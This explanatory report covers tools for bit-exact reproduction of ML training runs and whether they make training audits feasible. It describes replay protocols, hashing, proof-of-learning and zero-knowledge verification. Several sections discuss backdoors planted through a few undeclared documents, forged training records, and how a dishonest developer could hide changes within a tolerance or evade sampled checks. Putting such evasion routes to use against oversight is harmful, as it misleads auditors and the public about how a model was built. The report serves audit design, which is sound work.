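# Tools for reproducing machine-learning training runs, and whether they could make training audits feasible

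## How an auditor would check a training run by repeating it

A machine-learning model is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training is the computation that sets them. The program starts with random weights. It feeds the model some data, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly, and it repeats these steps many thousands of times. Usually only the developer knows which data went in and what the program did with them, so everyone else relies on the developer's word. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) points out that an auditor who knew the training data could aim tests at dangerous material in them, such as texts on writing cyber exploits, but that a developer could misreport the data.

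A training audit is an outside check on such claims. One way to do it is to repeat parts of the training and see whether the same numbers come out. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) outlined this method, and several groups have since built versions of it. The obstacle is that the same training program, run on two different machines, will usually give results that differ in their last binary digits (bits), even when nobody has cheated. Software called determinism libraries removes these differences but normally slows training somewhat. How practical these audits are depends a good deal on how well the libraries work.

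### One training step

Every training step repeats the same operations. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of data and produces predictions, and the program combines their errors into one number, the loss. The program then works back through the model to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally, in the update, a rule called the optimizer turns the gradient into a small change to each weight.

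For a large model, the developer spreads each training step over many graphics processors (GPUs). One example is Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained specifically so that others could audit it. The paper *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs. For most of the run, each step covered 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each GPU processed six batches of four sequences, adding up the gradients as it went, and then the 48 GPUs combined their totals to update the weights.

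This way of dividing the batch is called data parallelism, and the combining operation is called a collective. A big enough model has to be split as well. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways to do this. Tensor parallelism cuts individual matrix multiplications into pieces that sit on different processors, and context parallelism cuts a long input into chunks. Models are also split to save memory. In one common scheme, described in *LLMTailor* (2026), each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest of a layer from its neighbours just before it needs them. Nearly all of these arrangements break a long sum into partial sums that the processors must add together later, which is where the difficulty of reproducing a run bit for bit begins.

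### Why the weights alone cannot restart a run

To repeat step 5,000, an auditor has to restore the exact training state from the end of step 4,999. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) treats a step as a function that takes the training state S(i−1) and a batch x(i) and returns the next training state S(i). The training state is everything the next step depends on. The paper lists the weights, the optimizer's stored values, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule (which sets how large the updates are), the step counters and the position in the data.

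The optimizer's values matter most in practice. AdamW, the optimizer in both of these projects, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by roughly the learning rate times the average gradient, divided by the square root of the average square. If an auditor loads the saved weights but resets the averages and the step counter, AdamW's correction for starting the averages at zero makes the first average equal to the current gradient and the second equal to its square. The ratio is then +1 or −1, so practically every weight moves by the full learning rate, regardless of its gradient's size. In the real run, a weight whose gradient kept changing sign would hardly have moved. The replay therefore goes wrong at its first step, which would make an honest developer appear to have cheated.

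These values also take up most of the space. Donaghy and colleagues store each weight in 16 bits but each of its two averages in 32, so a full saved copy of Open-1B's training state needs about 3 gigabytes for the weights and 13 for the optimizer. The file that a developer releases normally contains only the weights. PyTorch is a widely used software framework for training, and its tutorial on saving models includes instructions to save more than the weights if the user wants to resume a run.

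A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state. Developers already make checkpoints because hardware fails and runs need restarting. *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on a method for adjusting the learning rate during training, describes a test in which the experimenters forced the learning rate up eightfold, then rolled back to a checkpoint that held the full training state. The run returned to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the reference run, on exactly the same data samples. That is practically perfect for a developer, but it is not a bit-for-bit match.

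The checkpoint's format can also be awkward for an outsider. In the slicing scheme above, each GPU writes its own slice of the optimizer values, and recovery loads each slice back onto the corresponding GPU. An auditor with eight GPUs who receives 48 slices would first have to reassemble them.

### Why the bits differ

Computers store most of the numbers in training in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits and round off the rest. The 32-bit format keeps 24 digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. Just above that, it can represent only every second whole number, so it cannot represent 16,777,217.

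Now add 1 to 2^24, and then add 1 again:

- (2^24 + 1) + 1. The first addition should give 16,777,217, which the format lacks. The value lies exactly halfway between two neighbours, and the standard rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is zero, 16,777,216. The second addition goes the same way. Result: 16,777,216.
- 2^24 + (1 + 1). The bracket gives 2 exactly, and 2^24 + 2 is a number the format has. Result: 16,777,218.

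Floating-point addition isn't associative, so the result of a long sum depends on its reduction order, the order in which the machine adds the terms. A GPU that splits the same sum into different partial sums will get slightly different digits. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) warns that, for this reason, two mathematically identical calculations may not match bit for bit. Processors also differ in how they round and in which kernels (the low-level routines for operations such as matrix multiplication) they select, but reduction order alone is enough to make a bit-for-bit comparison fail.

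The discrepancy in the example is about one part in eight million. But each step starts from the previous step's result, so a difference at one step carries into all the later ones.

### Three kinds of sameness

"The same result" can mean several things. The literature has no settled terms for these meanings, though the distinctions vary less than the terms do. Donaghy and colleagues use the terms determinism and reproducibility, while Rhyner and colleagues use run-to-run, parallelization and hardware invariance.

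Run-to-run determinism means that the same program on the same hardware and software gives the same bits every time. Every audit that compares bits needs it, because if the developer's own machines cannot reproduce their output, the auditor can conclude nothing from a mismatch. Determinism is also sufficient when the auditor works on a copy of the original set-up, with the same GPU model, number of GPUs, split and software versions. Xia and colleagues work under nearly these conditions. Their auditor uses a matching type of processor and matching software, and in their tests on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps were bit-identical.

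Layout invariance means that the result stays the same when the developer splits the work over a different number of processors or in a different way. Run-to-run determinism doesn't guarantee it. Rhyner and colleagues got bitwise identical results when they repeated a training run of an 8-billion-weight model on two GPUs, but they got a different loss when they split the same model over four and changed nothing else. An auditor needs layout invariance, or some substitute for it, when working with a much smaller cluster than the developer's, which will usually be the case.

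As a substitute, Donaghy and colleagues offer an audit program that takes the original number of GPUs as an input and does each GPU's work in turn on a single machine, adding the partial gradients in the order the cluster used. Memory use stays manageable because the program holds at most one partial gradient at a time. The design is clever, but Rhyner and colleagues observe that the Open-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices.

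The data also have to arrive in the same order. Ordinary data loaders distribute the batches differently when the number of GPUs changes. Open-1B avoids this by numbering all the pieces of text in one fixed sequence before assigning them, so that with R data-parallel workers, piece m goes to worker m mod R. In *Zephon*, Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026) present a data loader with the same property, which they call elastic determinism. They designed it to let researchers compare experiments fairly when GPUs are scarce, but it also helps with audits.

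Cross-hardware reproducibility means getting exactly the same bits on processors of different models or from different makers. The auditor needs it when the original type of chip is unavailable, perhaps because the audit takes place years later, or when many volunteers will each check a few steps on whatever machine they own, as Gensyn hopes for Open-1B. Ordinary frameworks don't offer it. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) does not guarantee identical results across platforms, or even across PyTorch releases, with the same random seed.

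### From commitment to comparison

The audit also needs a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit to the contents of a record by publishing its hash while keeping the record private. If the auditor later receives the record, recomputing the hash will reveal any alteration.

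With that, the procedure runs roughly as follows. The order is that of Xia and colleagues, and other proposals vary the details.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the specification of the run, which includes the code and settings.
2. During training, the program hashes a record of every step and saves a full checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. After the last step, the developer publishes one hash that covers all the records.
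4. Only then does the auditor pick the steps to check, with some randomness.
5. For each chosen step the developer hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches used since. The auditor confirms that they match the published hashes, loads the checkpoint, repeats the steps and compares the hashes of the results with the record.

Repeating recorded steps this way is called a replay. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, the spacing Gensyn published, an auditor who picked step 43,737 would start from the checkpoint at step 43,700 and replay 37 steps.

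The developer has to publish its records before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could compute those steps honestly and invent the rest. Xia and colleagues propose basing the choice on a public source of random numbers that releases its value only after the records are final, although their prototype generates its random numbers locally.

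The single hash in the third stage is usually the root of a Merkle tree. The program hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one is left. To show that a record belongs to the tree, the developer supplies the record and one neighbouring hash per level. For a run as long as Open-1B's, that is at most 17 hashes. According to the 2020 paper, the intermediate hashes reveal nothing about the data, so the developer only has to disclose the data for the chosen steps.

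The developer must keep every checkpoint the auditor might ask for, which takes a lot of storage. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces this burden by committing at the end of each epoch (one pass through the data) and only then choosing which segments to check, so the developer can delete the checkpoints for the other segments.

Xia and colleagues tried the whole sequence on 100 steps of fine-tuning, or further training, of a 7-billion-weight model, with a checkpoint every five steps. They planted a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the update's size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor's program drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven. The eighth was step 35, which it rejected because the recorded update size was zero and the replay gave about 0.085. The program then stopped. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults, and an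 honest run passed. The test shows that the parts work together, though only on a small scale and with faults the experimenters chose.

If one bit of the replayed state differs, its hash will be completely different, and the auditor cannot tell from the hash whether the cause was a rounding difference or fraud. A scheme that compares hashes therefore needs replays that match the original bit for bit under the conditions of the audit. The alternative is a tolerance check, which accepts a replay that ends close enough to the recorded state. *SciCheck* uses such a check, measuring how far the replay ends from the recorded weights relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

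Proposals also differ on who repeats what, and where. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the auditor repeats the entire training procedure, builds a second Merkle tree and compares the two roots. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the developer's machine commits to a compressed fingerprint of the state at every step, and replays are only occasional. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the replay on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, to protect the developer's secrets.

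A passed audit does not prove that the developer recorded every step truthfully or that the training data was harmless. Publishing a hash stops the developer from changing a record later, but the record may already be false, and only replaying the false stretch will expose it. If the developer tampers with step 500 and then computes everything from step 501 onward correctly from the tampered state, each of those later steps will pass. How many steps an auditor would have to sample is therefore a large question of its own. Harmful data that the developer openly declared will also replay perfectly. Donaghy and colleagues accept this for Open-1B, where their audit tells the auditor what went into the model but does not remove its biases.

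### Training a similar model from a published recipe

Several open projects, including OLMo and Pythia, publish their weights together with the training data and instructions, so anyone with enough computing power can train a comparable model. This is useful for research, but it falls short of an audit by replay because a comparable result doesn't show that the published model was trained as described. A few undeclared documents can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), according to Donaghy and colleagues, and their effect could go unnoticed among the ordinary differences between two runs.

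Those differences are large. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) retrained a published billion-weight model from scratch twice, with the same code, the same data in the same order and bit-identical starting weights, but on different GPUs from the original. They then gave all the models the same safety training and recorded which manipulative prompts got past each one's refusals. By that measure, the repeated runs resembled the original only slightly more than a run from a new random seed did.

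A replay avoids most of this drift because it starts from the developer's recorded state, so rounding differences can grow for only a few dozen steps instead of the whole run. Using identical machines would not have prevented the drift in full reruns from the recipe. Chang and colleagues trained their two copies on the same type of GPU with the same software, and the copies were barely more similar to each other than to the original.

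## Four views on what determinism tools would achieve

People who work on training audits disagree about how much improving determinism libraries would help. Some think bit-identical reproduction is the only thing missing. Others think close agreement is enough. A third group thinks exact reproduction is too burdensome to require of a whole industry, and that cryptography or special hardware should do the checking. A fourth view is that auditors mostly lack other things, such as permission to inspect training runs.

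Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who is cheating. A contractor who hides a backdoor, a thief who claims to have trained a stolen model, and a government that conceals a training run require different checks.

### Only identical bits will do

The case for exact replay is that even a small change to training can be harmful. Donaghy and colleagues argue that existing checks give only probabilistic assurance and could miss the few documents that plant a backdoor. A tolerance check has to accept an honest developer's rounding differences, so a dishonest developer can hide changes of the same size, and a handful of poisoned documents may shift the weights by less than the tolerance. If the auditor requires identical bits, there is no tolerance to exploit, and one undeclared document in a batch will almost certainly change the hash.

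Donaghy and colleagues sort today's models by how much outsiders can see. The public can only query a closed model, can download the weights of an open-weight model, and also gets the training data and recipe for an open-source model. They propose "fully auditable" as the next tier, in which anyone can check every operation on every piece of data. Gensyn's volunteers would together have to certify every step of a run.

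A second argument for exactness is that it would help settle disputes about how a model was trained. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, gives the example of an education start-up that hires a company to fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on its teaching material. The company might slip in misinformation, plant a backdoor or stop early to save money. A suspicious start-up could ask an auditor to repeat the training, but the auditor could also be wrong or corrupt. The company and the auditor therefore need evidence that a judge with very little computing power can check. They compare hashes of their checkpoints, halving the disputed stretch each time, until they find where they first disagree. With a thousand checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. But if rounding differences give two honest parties different hashes,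 the search will find a dispute in every run, and honest companies would be blamed along with dishonest ones.

Srivastava and colleagues also saw problems with the alternatives. They cited published attacks that forge records when the auditor only checks whether the weights are close. They thought cryptographic proofs were too slow, since a recent system took 22 minutes to train on a single batch of 16 inputs. They thought trusted hardware was fragile, because an attacker who extracts the secret key from one GPU destroys the guarantee for all clients.

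Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, makes the argument in terms of policy. Copyleft licences oblige anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code. This protects users because anyone can compile the source into the program. Hatta argues that AI has broken this correspondence between source and program. The most demanding class of the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation scheme for grading model releases, requires 17 components, including the raw training data and intermediate checkpoints. Releasing all 17 still doesn't show that the published weights came from them.

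Nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them, so Hatta thinks the only possible audit is to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed output. Free-software projects such as Debian have worked on this for ordinary programs for over a decade, calling it reproducible builds, because publishing source code doesn't protect users if the machine that compiles it is compromised. Hatta wants the same practice for AI training, though he concedes that full reproducibility is difficult. Recompiling a program also takes far less computation than retraining a model, so the analogy is better support for the goal than for the claim that it is practical.

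### Close agreement is enough

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) treat rounding noise as something an auditor can measure and allow for. A proof-of-learning is a record of a run's intermediate weights and the batches used between them, kept by the trainer to show later that it did the work. They intended it for settling who owns a model after a theft and for checking the work of strangers' computers in a shared training run. In both cases the cheat wants to avoid the computation of training, so it is enough that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training honestly.

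Jia and colleagues argue that forgery meets this condition because gradient descent is hard to run backwards. A thief who holds only the final weights, they say, would need a lot of computation to reconstruct a plausible training history. The auditor checks selected segments against a tolerance, using different hardware if necessary. The right tolerance depends on the hardware, the model and the data, and one rule of thumb is the average size of a few training updates. Jia and colleagues also suggest that the law could prescribe acceptable ranges.

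This approach is practical because a developer can keep its fast kernels and ordinary software and only has to log more. A determinism library, by contrast, would slow down every honest developer to catch the few who cheat.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud consider a more determined opponent, a developer who has trained on forbidden data and will spend heavily to hide it. They accept that their audit will miss small changes, because any audit that uses far less compute than the training run is almost certain to overlook a dataset that differs in only a few data points. This limit has little to do with rounding, and it applies to exact replay too, because matching bits makes the test more sensitive only at the steps the auditor repeats.

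Choi and colleagues therefore test every segment of the run for substantial deviations, using methods that need little computing. One test relies on the fact that language models briefly do unusually well on text they have just trained on. An auditor can still retrain segments that look suspicious and check that the results match within a tolerance. Choi and colleagues estimate that their approach takes as little as 1.3 per cent of the original run's computing.

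They rely on commitments to guard against forged records. A developer must fix its random starting weights and data order in advance, so it cannot pick convenient starting weights or construct batches that push the weights towards a chosen result. They also assume what cryptographers call a covert adversary, someone who cheats only when expecting to get away with it. A good chance of detection is enough to deter such an adversary, so the auditor does not need certainty. They present their methods as an opening proposal for others to attack, and do not claim that the methods are provably robust.

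### Exactness costs too much, so check another way

Bit-exact replay requires the framework, mathematical libraries, collectives, compiler, custom kernels and data pipeline all to behave the same way every time. Some operations have no deterministic version, and developers can't repair much of the code because chip makers keep it closed. An update to any part can change the bits without anyone noticing, so a company with a large fleet would have to keep its software frozen or retest everything after every update. A single carefully built model such as Open-1B does little to answer the critics, who are worried about every run on every machine.

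They also argue that because the slowdown affects honest and dishonest work alike, everyone has an economic reason to move serious training to machines outside the scheme. Under a strict audit regime, auditors could end up seeing only the training that developers are willing to disclose.

If that is right, the auditor should find another way to check, perhaps a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a design in which the auditor repeats none of the training. The developer makes commitments before training, as it would for a replay, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own machines. A proof program checks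 samples of the arithmetic against the published hashes, and the auditor receives a proof but none of the data. Auditor-owned devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic between machines, as independent evidence that the computation took place.

Earlier proof systems first converted the model to a simpler kind of arithmetic, so they proved a computation slightly different from the one the GPUs had done. The new design would check the GPUs' actual floating-point results, including rounding. It is still a blueprint with thirteen open problems, and a deployable proof of concept is estimated to be about 36 months away.

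Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more optimistic about determinism than the critics. Their design requires the developer's own cluster to repeat a step bit for bit, or its results will not match the published hashes. It does not require the developer's chips to agree with someone else's, which would be considerably harder. They estimate that determinism would add 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to the cost of training, which would fit their requirement that verification add no more than a single-digit percentage.

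Hardware-based auditing also depends on being able to repeat training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposes that firmware on AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the weights held in memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each copy to the record of a declared training run. This could expose undeclared runs, which replaying declared runs cannot do. But to confirm that the record explains the copy, somebody would have to retrain part of the run, at least approximately. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features.

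Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are sceptical of dedicated verification chips. They expect the chips to take six to ten years to reach regulators, and they doubt that an international agreement could depend on products from a few vendors. So the people who want to replace the auditor's replay do not agree on a replacement, and both proposals here still involve repeating some training.

### Auditors lack other things first

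The remaining view is more an objection than a school of thought. It has no obvious advocate, but it follows from writing on third-party audits and international agreements.

Even if a free library made every training run exactly reproducible without slowing it down, an auditor checking a leading company's model would still need the code, training data, checkpoints and logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to source code and training data as highly limited. Developers decide what third parties get, which is often no more than the ability to send queries to the model. A determinism library would supply none of the three things named in the title of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

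Secrecy is one reason for the refusals. Choi and colleagues assume an auditor whom the developer trusts with its weights and data, and leave confidentiality to future work. That assumption does not hold between rival governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys more than 20 verification mechanisms with the aim of protecting company secrets, state secrets and personal data at the same time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the main challenges, along with the burden of proving that something did not happen.

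The records also have to exist, because no library can recover optimizer values that the developer threw away or a data order that was never logged. The auditor needs computers as well. Choi and colleagues calculate that a government which reran every training run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Repeating a small sample takes far less computing, although even a single step of a very large model is a lot for an outsider to run.

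Open-1B fits the objection fairly well. Gensyn could invite audits because it released the data, code and checkpoints. The companies behind the closed models that Donaghy and colleagues criticise keep these private for reasons other than slow kernels. Supporters of exact replay can cite Hatta's point that even complete access would not show where the weights came from. A company might also be more willing to give an auditor access to a few training steps if the result would be decisive. On that reading, the objection is about which problem to fix first, and determinism would matter more as access improved.

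### The disputed questions

The disagreements come down to the following.

1. What do PyTorch and the other standard frameworks already guarantee, and does the guarantee survive an update? The critics' complaint about upkeep depends on this.
2. Why does the same run differ on other machines? A short list of known causes would favour a library that fixes them, and causes buried in closed vendor code would favour the critics.
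3. Can any method give identical results on different chips and different numbers of chips, for models as large as the ones that worry people?
4. What has exactness cost in real training runs, and does it repay the developer in some other way, for example by exposing faulty hardware?
5. Can a cheat do anything useful within a tolerance? If not, proof-of-learning is the cheaper answer and Gensyn's kernels are a luxury.
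6. How much of a run must the auditor repeat? Choi and colleagues expect a cheap audit to miss small changes, and Gensyn's reply is to have volunteers cover every step.
7. Do the methods carry over to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its own attempts receive? Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave it out of their first design, and Srivastava and colleagues object that the tests of Choi and colleagues do not cover it.
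8. Can an auditor check a run without seeing the developer's secrets, and can proofs or special chips take over from repetition?
9. Who would build the missing tools, and who would pay for the slower training?

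## What PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and Megatron guarantee

The standard frameworks already have settings for bit-exact training, though most are off by default because they slow training down. A developer who turns them on can expect run-to-run determinism as long as the hardware, software versions and division of work stay the same. Apart from a few partial exceptions, the frameworks don't guarantee layout invariance or cross-hardware reproducibility.

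### What PyTorch's switch does

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights, to shuffle the data and often for dropout, a technique that disables random parts of the model at each step. Setting a seed, the number from which a random-number generator starts, makes the generator produce the same sequence every time. One PyTorch call seeds the generators for the CPU and the GPU, but Python and the numerical library NumPy have their own generators, which the developer must seed separately.

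Seeds do not control the order in which a GPU adds up a sum. PyTorch has a general switch for this, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input on the same software and hardware. The page lists 23 cases in which the switch makes an operation use a deterministic version, including convolutions and several ways of adding values into a table. In another 22 cases, PyTorch has no deterministic version and stops the program with an error. These include the usual loss for speech recognition, some image-resizing methods, and running totals of floating-point numbers on a GPU.

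PyTorch's error for non-deterministic operations is useful to an auditor because it stops the run instead of letting its results vary unnoticed. A developer can turn the error into a warning by setting `warn_only=True`, and the run then continues with the non-deterministic code. A configuration file can therefore show determinism as switched on when PyTorch isn't enforcing it.

PyTorch's documentation is inconsistent about the GPU version of `index_add_`. It gives this as an example of an operation that raises an error under `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms`, but the page on that setting lists `index_add` among the operations that change to a deterministic version. The setting also does not detect a program that writes several values to the same memory location at once, in which case the location keeps the last value written.

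Attention needs the most care. In this operation each token gathers information from other tokens by comparing its "query" with their "keys" and combining their "values". PyTorch has four interchangeable kernels for it, and PyTorch documents how each behaves:

- The plain mathematical version is deterministic in both directions once the general switch is on.
- FlashAttention is deterministic in the forward pass. Its ordinary backward pass is not, but the switch selects a slower one that is.
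- The memory-efficient version may split the sum over the keys to save time. The switch forces it to use a single split.
- The cuDNN version (cuDNN is NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines) has a deterministic backward pass for one number format, but PyTorch hasn't connected it yet. The switch disables this kernel altogether.

Even with the switch on, the four kernels add numbers in different orders, so their results may differ. An auditor has to know which kernel the developer used.

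Runs can also differ when software chooses kernels by timing them. cuDNN can time several convolution algorithms on each new input size and keep the fastest. Small variations in the timings can lead to a different choice on the next run, even on the same machine. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, tunes matrix multiplications, attention and reductions in a similar way. PyTorch's deterministic switch turns off Inductor's tuning wherever it would affect the numerical results, while a separate setting controls cuDNN's timing.

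PyTorch warns that deterministic operations are often slower but does not say by how much. Rhyner and colleagues provide an indirect measurement. On AMD MI350X GPUs, they compared their own exact method with ordinary 16-bit training and with 16-bit training in PyTorch's deterministic mode. On the larger inputs, their method was up to 1.24 times as fast as the ordinary version and up to 1.70 times as fast as the deterministic one. In at least one configuration, deterministic mode must therefore have lengthened a training step by roughly 37 per cent over ordinary 16-bit training (1.70 ÷ 1.24 = 1.37). On smaller inputs with tensor parallelism, the two comparisons gave nearly the same range, which suggests a much smaller slowdown there.

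### A configuration that repeats a run on one machine

The following set-up should make a PyTorch run on one GPU reproducible bit for bit. `data`, `build_model` and `train` stand for the developer's own code.

```python
import os, random
os.environ["CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG"] = ":4096:8"            # 1
import numpy as np
import torch
from torch.nn.attention import sdpa_kernel, SDPBackend

random.seed(7); np.random.seed(7); torch.manual_seed(7)      # 2
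torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True, warn_only=False)    # 3
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False                       # 4

def seed_loader(worker):                                     # 5
    s = torch.initial_seed() % 2**32
    random.seed(s); np.random.seed(s)

order = torch.Generator(); order.manual_seed(7)              # 6
loader = torch.utils.data.DataLoader(
    data, batch_size=4, shuffle=True, num_workers=2,
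    worker_init_fn=seed_loader, generator=order)

model = build_model()
with sdpa_kernel([SDPBackend.FLASH_ATTENTION]):              # 7
    train(model, loader)
```

1. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, can give varying results when several streams of work share its temporary memory. This line gives it a fixed set of eight buffers. It has to come before the program first uses the GPU.
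2. These calls seed the three separate random-number generators. They come before the program builds the model, because the starting weights are random.
3. This is the general switch, with errors instead of warnings.
4. This stops cuDNN from choosing a convolution algorithm by timing. A language model has few convolutions or none, so the line usually costs nothing.
5. PyTorch loads data in background processes, each with its own Python and NumPy generators. The function gives each process a repeatable seed.
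6. A separate generator fixes the order in which the loader shuffles the data, so that random draws elsewhere in the program can't change it.
7. This restricts attention to one kernel. Because of line 3, that kernel uses its deterministic backward pass.

A developer can test the set-up by running it twice from the beginning, saving the full training state each time and comparing hashes of the two states. Comparing printed losses is a weaker test, because they show only a few digits and a small difference in the weights may not affect them for many steps.

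Seeds also let an auditor repeat a run only from the start. Replaying from a checkpoint requires the saved random-number state, because seeding again would restart the random numbers from step 1.

### JAX and TensorFlow

In JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, the program passes an explicit key to every random function instead of relying on a hidden generator that advances with each call. The same key always gives the same numbers, so the program splits the key whenever it needs fresh ones. JAX's default generator uses integer arithmetic, which avoids rounding, and produces the same random bits on CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI chips). If the developer derives each step's key from a master key and the step number, an auditor can recreate the random numbers for any step without a saved generator state.

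By default, JAX's arithmetic is no more repeatable than PyTorch's. JAX compiles programs with XLA, and on GPUs the compiled program may use operations whose results vary between runs. The flag `--xla_gpu_deterministic_ops=true` restricts XLA to repeatable versions of these operations, which can be slower, and stops it from tuning kernels by timing them. If an operation has no repeatable version, compilation fails. XLA can also save its tuning choices to a file and load them in a later run, so a developer could keep the faster tuned kernels and give the auditor the file, provided the kernels themselves are deterministic.

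TensorFlow, Google's older framework, needs two calls to make operations deterministic. `tf.keras.utils.set_random_seed` seeds Python, NumPy and TensorFlow together. `tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism`, much like PyTorch's switch, makes operations give identical outputs for identical inputs on the same hardware. Operations without a deterministic version then raise an error, as do random operations if the program has set no seed. The data pipeline may slow down because TensorFlow runs some random preprocessing steps one at a time instead of in parallel. Results can still change with a new version of TensorFlow.

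On TPUs, the compiler fixes the order of most operations before the program starts, which removes much of the variation that comes from GPU threads finishing at different times. Two runs of the same compiled program on the same TPU set-up will normally produce bitwise identical results. A new compiler version or a different number of TPUs can still change the compiled program and therefore the results.

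### Sums that cross several GPUs

All the PyTorch settings above apply within a single GPU. When several GPUs add up their gradients, a separate library performs this collective operation and determines the order of addition. On NVIDIA hardware the library is NCCL, and Rhyner and colleagues explain that it selects its method based on message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout.

The usual remedy is the setting `NCCL_ALGO=Ring`. In a ring, each GPU receives a partial sum from one neighbour, adds its own contribution and passes the result to the next. The order of addition is then the same on every run with the same GPUs, but it differs between 24 GPUs and 48, so the setting doesn't give layout invariance.

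AMD uses the same variable in Primus, its toolkit for launching training jobs. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* lists what happens when a user sets `PRIMUS_DETERMINISTIC=1`:

- Collectives use the ring, which gives up faster methods designed around the network's layout.
- rocBLAS, AMD's matrix library, stops using atomic additions, in which GPU threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Matrix multiplication slows down.
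- Transformer Engine, a library of ready-made model layers, may use only deterministic kernels.
- Primus disables PyTorch's compiler entirely, along with the automatic tuning of kernels.

PyTorch treats its compiler as safe in deterministic mode, while AMD turns the compiler off to avoid what it calls race conditions. AMD's choice is more cautious but gives up all of the compiler's speed-ups. AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation and advises against it for production runs. This is a serious obstacle for audits, because the auditor needs the production run itself to be repeatable.

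Huawei's chips have a similar option. The manual for Huawei's collective library describes a variable, `HCCL_DETERMINISTIC`, that makes the combining operations repeatable and is off by default. On one product generation it covers four kinds of collective, while on the next the collectives are already deterministic in one execution mode, regardless of the variable's setting.

### Megatron Core and other large-scale trainers

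Developers of large models rarely write their own code to split a model across thousands of GPUs. Many use Megatron Core, which NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* describes as a library of GPU-optimised building blocks. Megatron-LM is the accompanying example program.

Megatron has a `--deterministic-mode` option, but it isn't sufficient. The *Reproducibility* page in the documentation for vime, a tool that combines Megatron-LM with the vLLM inference engine, tells users to set three environment variables as well. These select the ring collective, forbid non-deterministic kernels in Transformer Engine and fix cuBLAS's buffers as in the example above. Users also have to uninstall FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel for NVIDIA GPUs. A developer who forgets one of these steps could have a run that is labelled deterministic but doesn't repeat.

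The most encouraging overhead figure is for Megatron Core, whose deterministic mode Rhyner and colleagues list as adding 2 per cent to the time of non-deterministic execution in tests with 8-bit and 4-bit number formats. They take the figure from *Scale Bitwise-Deterministic Pretraining with NVIDIA Megatron Core*, an October 2026 post by NVIDIA engineers Aithal, Harper and colleagues. NVIDIA was measuring its own software, so the figure should be checked independently. Rhyner and colleagues also record that the mode covers the backward pass and gives only run-to-run determinism. Changing the batch split, the number of GPUs under any of the usual kinds of parallelism, or the chip maker can change the result.

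The 2 per cent figure and the 37 per cent inferred from the AMD tests are both measured against non-deterministic training, but with different hardware, number formats and kernels. The gap suggests that the overhead depends mainly on whether someone has written a fast deterministic kernel for the operation, because otherwise the switch falls back on something slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a verification scheme fits the NVIDIA result but would be far too low for the worst AMD configuration.

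New models bring new kernels, which existing determinism settings may not cover. AMD describes this happening with DeepSeek-V4, a large open-weight language model. The version in the Primus toolkit includes custom kernels for several layers, and neither Primus's deterministic mode nor Megatron's affects them. AMD's engineers ran an eight-layer version twice on artificial data and compared the printed losses. Two components broke reproducibility in the backward pass: a kernel for the model's hyper-connections, which route information between layers, and the fast attention code, which used atomic additions.

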